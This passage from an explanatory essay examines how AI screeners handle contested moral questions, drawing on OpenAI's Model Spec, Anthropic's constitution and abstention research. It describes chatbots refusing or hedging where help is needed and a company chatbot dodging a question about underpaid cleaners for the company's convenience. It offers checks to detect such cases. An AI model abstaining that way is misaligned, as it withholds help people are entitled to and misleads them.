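Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, so these examples are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. But Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness for contested questions, which are hard by definition.

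Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, want Claude to help people in a way that treats them as intelligent adults, and they reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They also worry about what a model learns from blanket rules. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. A rule to abstain on every moral question could plausibly have the same effect.

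On contested political and social questions, however, the constitution's standard is "professional reticence", according to an analysis published by Lawfare. Claude should present balanced perspectives instead of arguing for one. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on related character traits, such as avoiding strong partisan positions and rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

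Both companies try to avoid verdicts on contested questions while still giving the user some help. Their guidance describes what they intend, and their models may behave differently. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about its current models. A developer who builds a screener on one of these models should test its responses to contested questions instead of relying on the published policy.

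The guidance also suits a conversation better than an automatic check, because the office assistant can't act on a survey of positions. The screener can still write a survey, but it should return "abstain" to the software and send the survey to whoever will make the decision.

### Is abstaining neutral?

Critics of abstention can fairly point out that it usually benefits somebody. If the charity fund supports last year's charity until the committee agrees on a new one, each abstention on the birth-control campaign helps last year's charity. A chatbot in 1850 that declined to judge slavery would have benefited slave owners more than slaves.

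An abstention isn't neutral, because doing nothing also has consequences. A verdict from the screener wouldn't be neutral either, and by abstaining the software can at least avoid recommending one side. The practical answer is to choose openly what happens by default after an abstention, and to limit how long that default lasts. The committee could agree to decide every contested request within two weeks, or hold the money in reserve until it decides so that neither charity gains from the delay. Some decisions can't wait, as with the donated kidney, and somebody must have the authority to make those at once.

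The slavery example supports a different reply. A developer who thinks an answer is clear enough to fix by rule, as in the earlier example of rejecting Roma job applicants, should not label the question "contested" just because many people dispute it. The developer must still decide which answers are clear enough. The *Lawfare* analysis finds a similar choice behind Anthropic's reticence, which it places in the tradition of the liberal philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different beliefs could all accept. Someone who thinks the state should promote one true faith would not consider that approach neutral.

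A company may also have its chatbot abstain for the company's own convenience. If employees ask whether the company underpays its cleaners, for example, the chatbot might answer that "people disagree about fair wages." Such abstentions are hard to spot one at a time because each can sound reasonable.

Unwarranted abstentions are easier to detect in bulk if each abstention must come with a checkable reason. The company could give a sample of the questions labelled "contested" to three outside reviewers, chosen for their differing views, who answer separately. On a question that divides people evenly, three independent reviewers would all agree only a quarter of the time. If they all agree on 95% of the questions about pay, those questions were probably not contested, and the developer should find out how they got the label.

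The most practical objection to abstention is that it can withhold help from someone who needs it. Suppose a manager tells a new employee to bill a customer for an invented debt, and the employee asks a chatbot whether that is wrong. "Only you can decide" would be a poor answer. The employee may already suspect it is wrong, and a plain "yes, and here is how to report it" could make it easier to refuse. An abstention could hurt someone with nobody else to ask much more than someone who can turn to a lawyer or an experienced friend.

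This is a strong argument against abstaining on every moral question, but it doesn't justify giving a verdict on contested ones. Many questions have a settled part and an open part, and a system can answer the first without the second. In the mailbox example, the screener could tell the employee that company policy forbids reading a colleague's mail without permission, and refer them to the privacy officer to decide whether an urgent contract justifies an exception.

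A developer who finds too many abstentions will want to retune the model to give more verdicts. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that abstention and safety refusal are distinct but linked inside language models. Retuning one can therefore affect the other. After retuning, the developer should check both that the model now gives a verdict on the invented debt and that it still refuses to guess a colleague's password.
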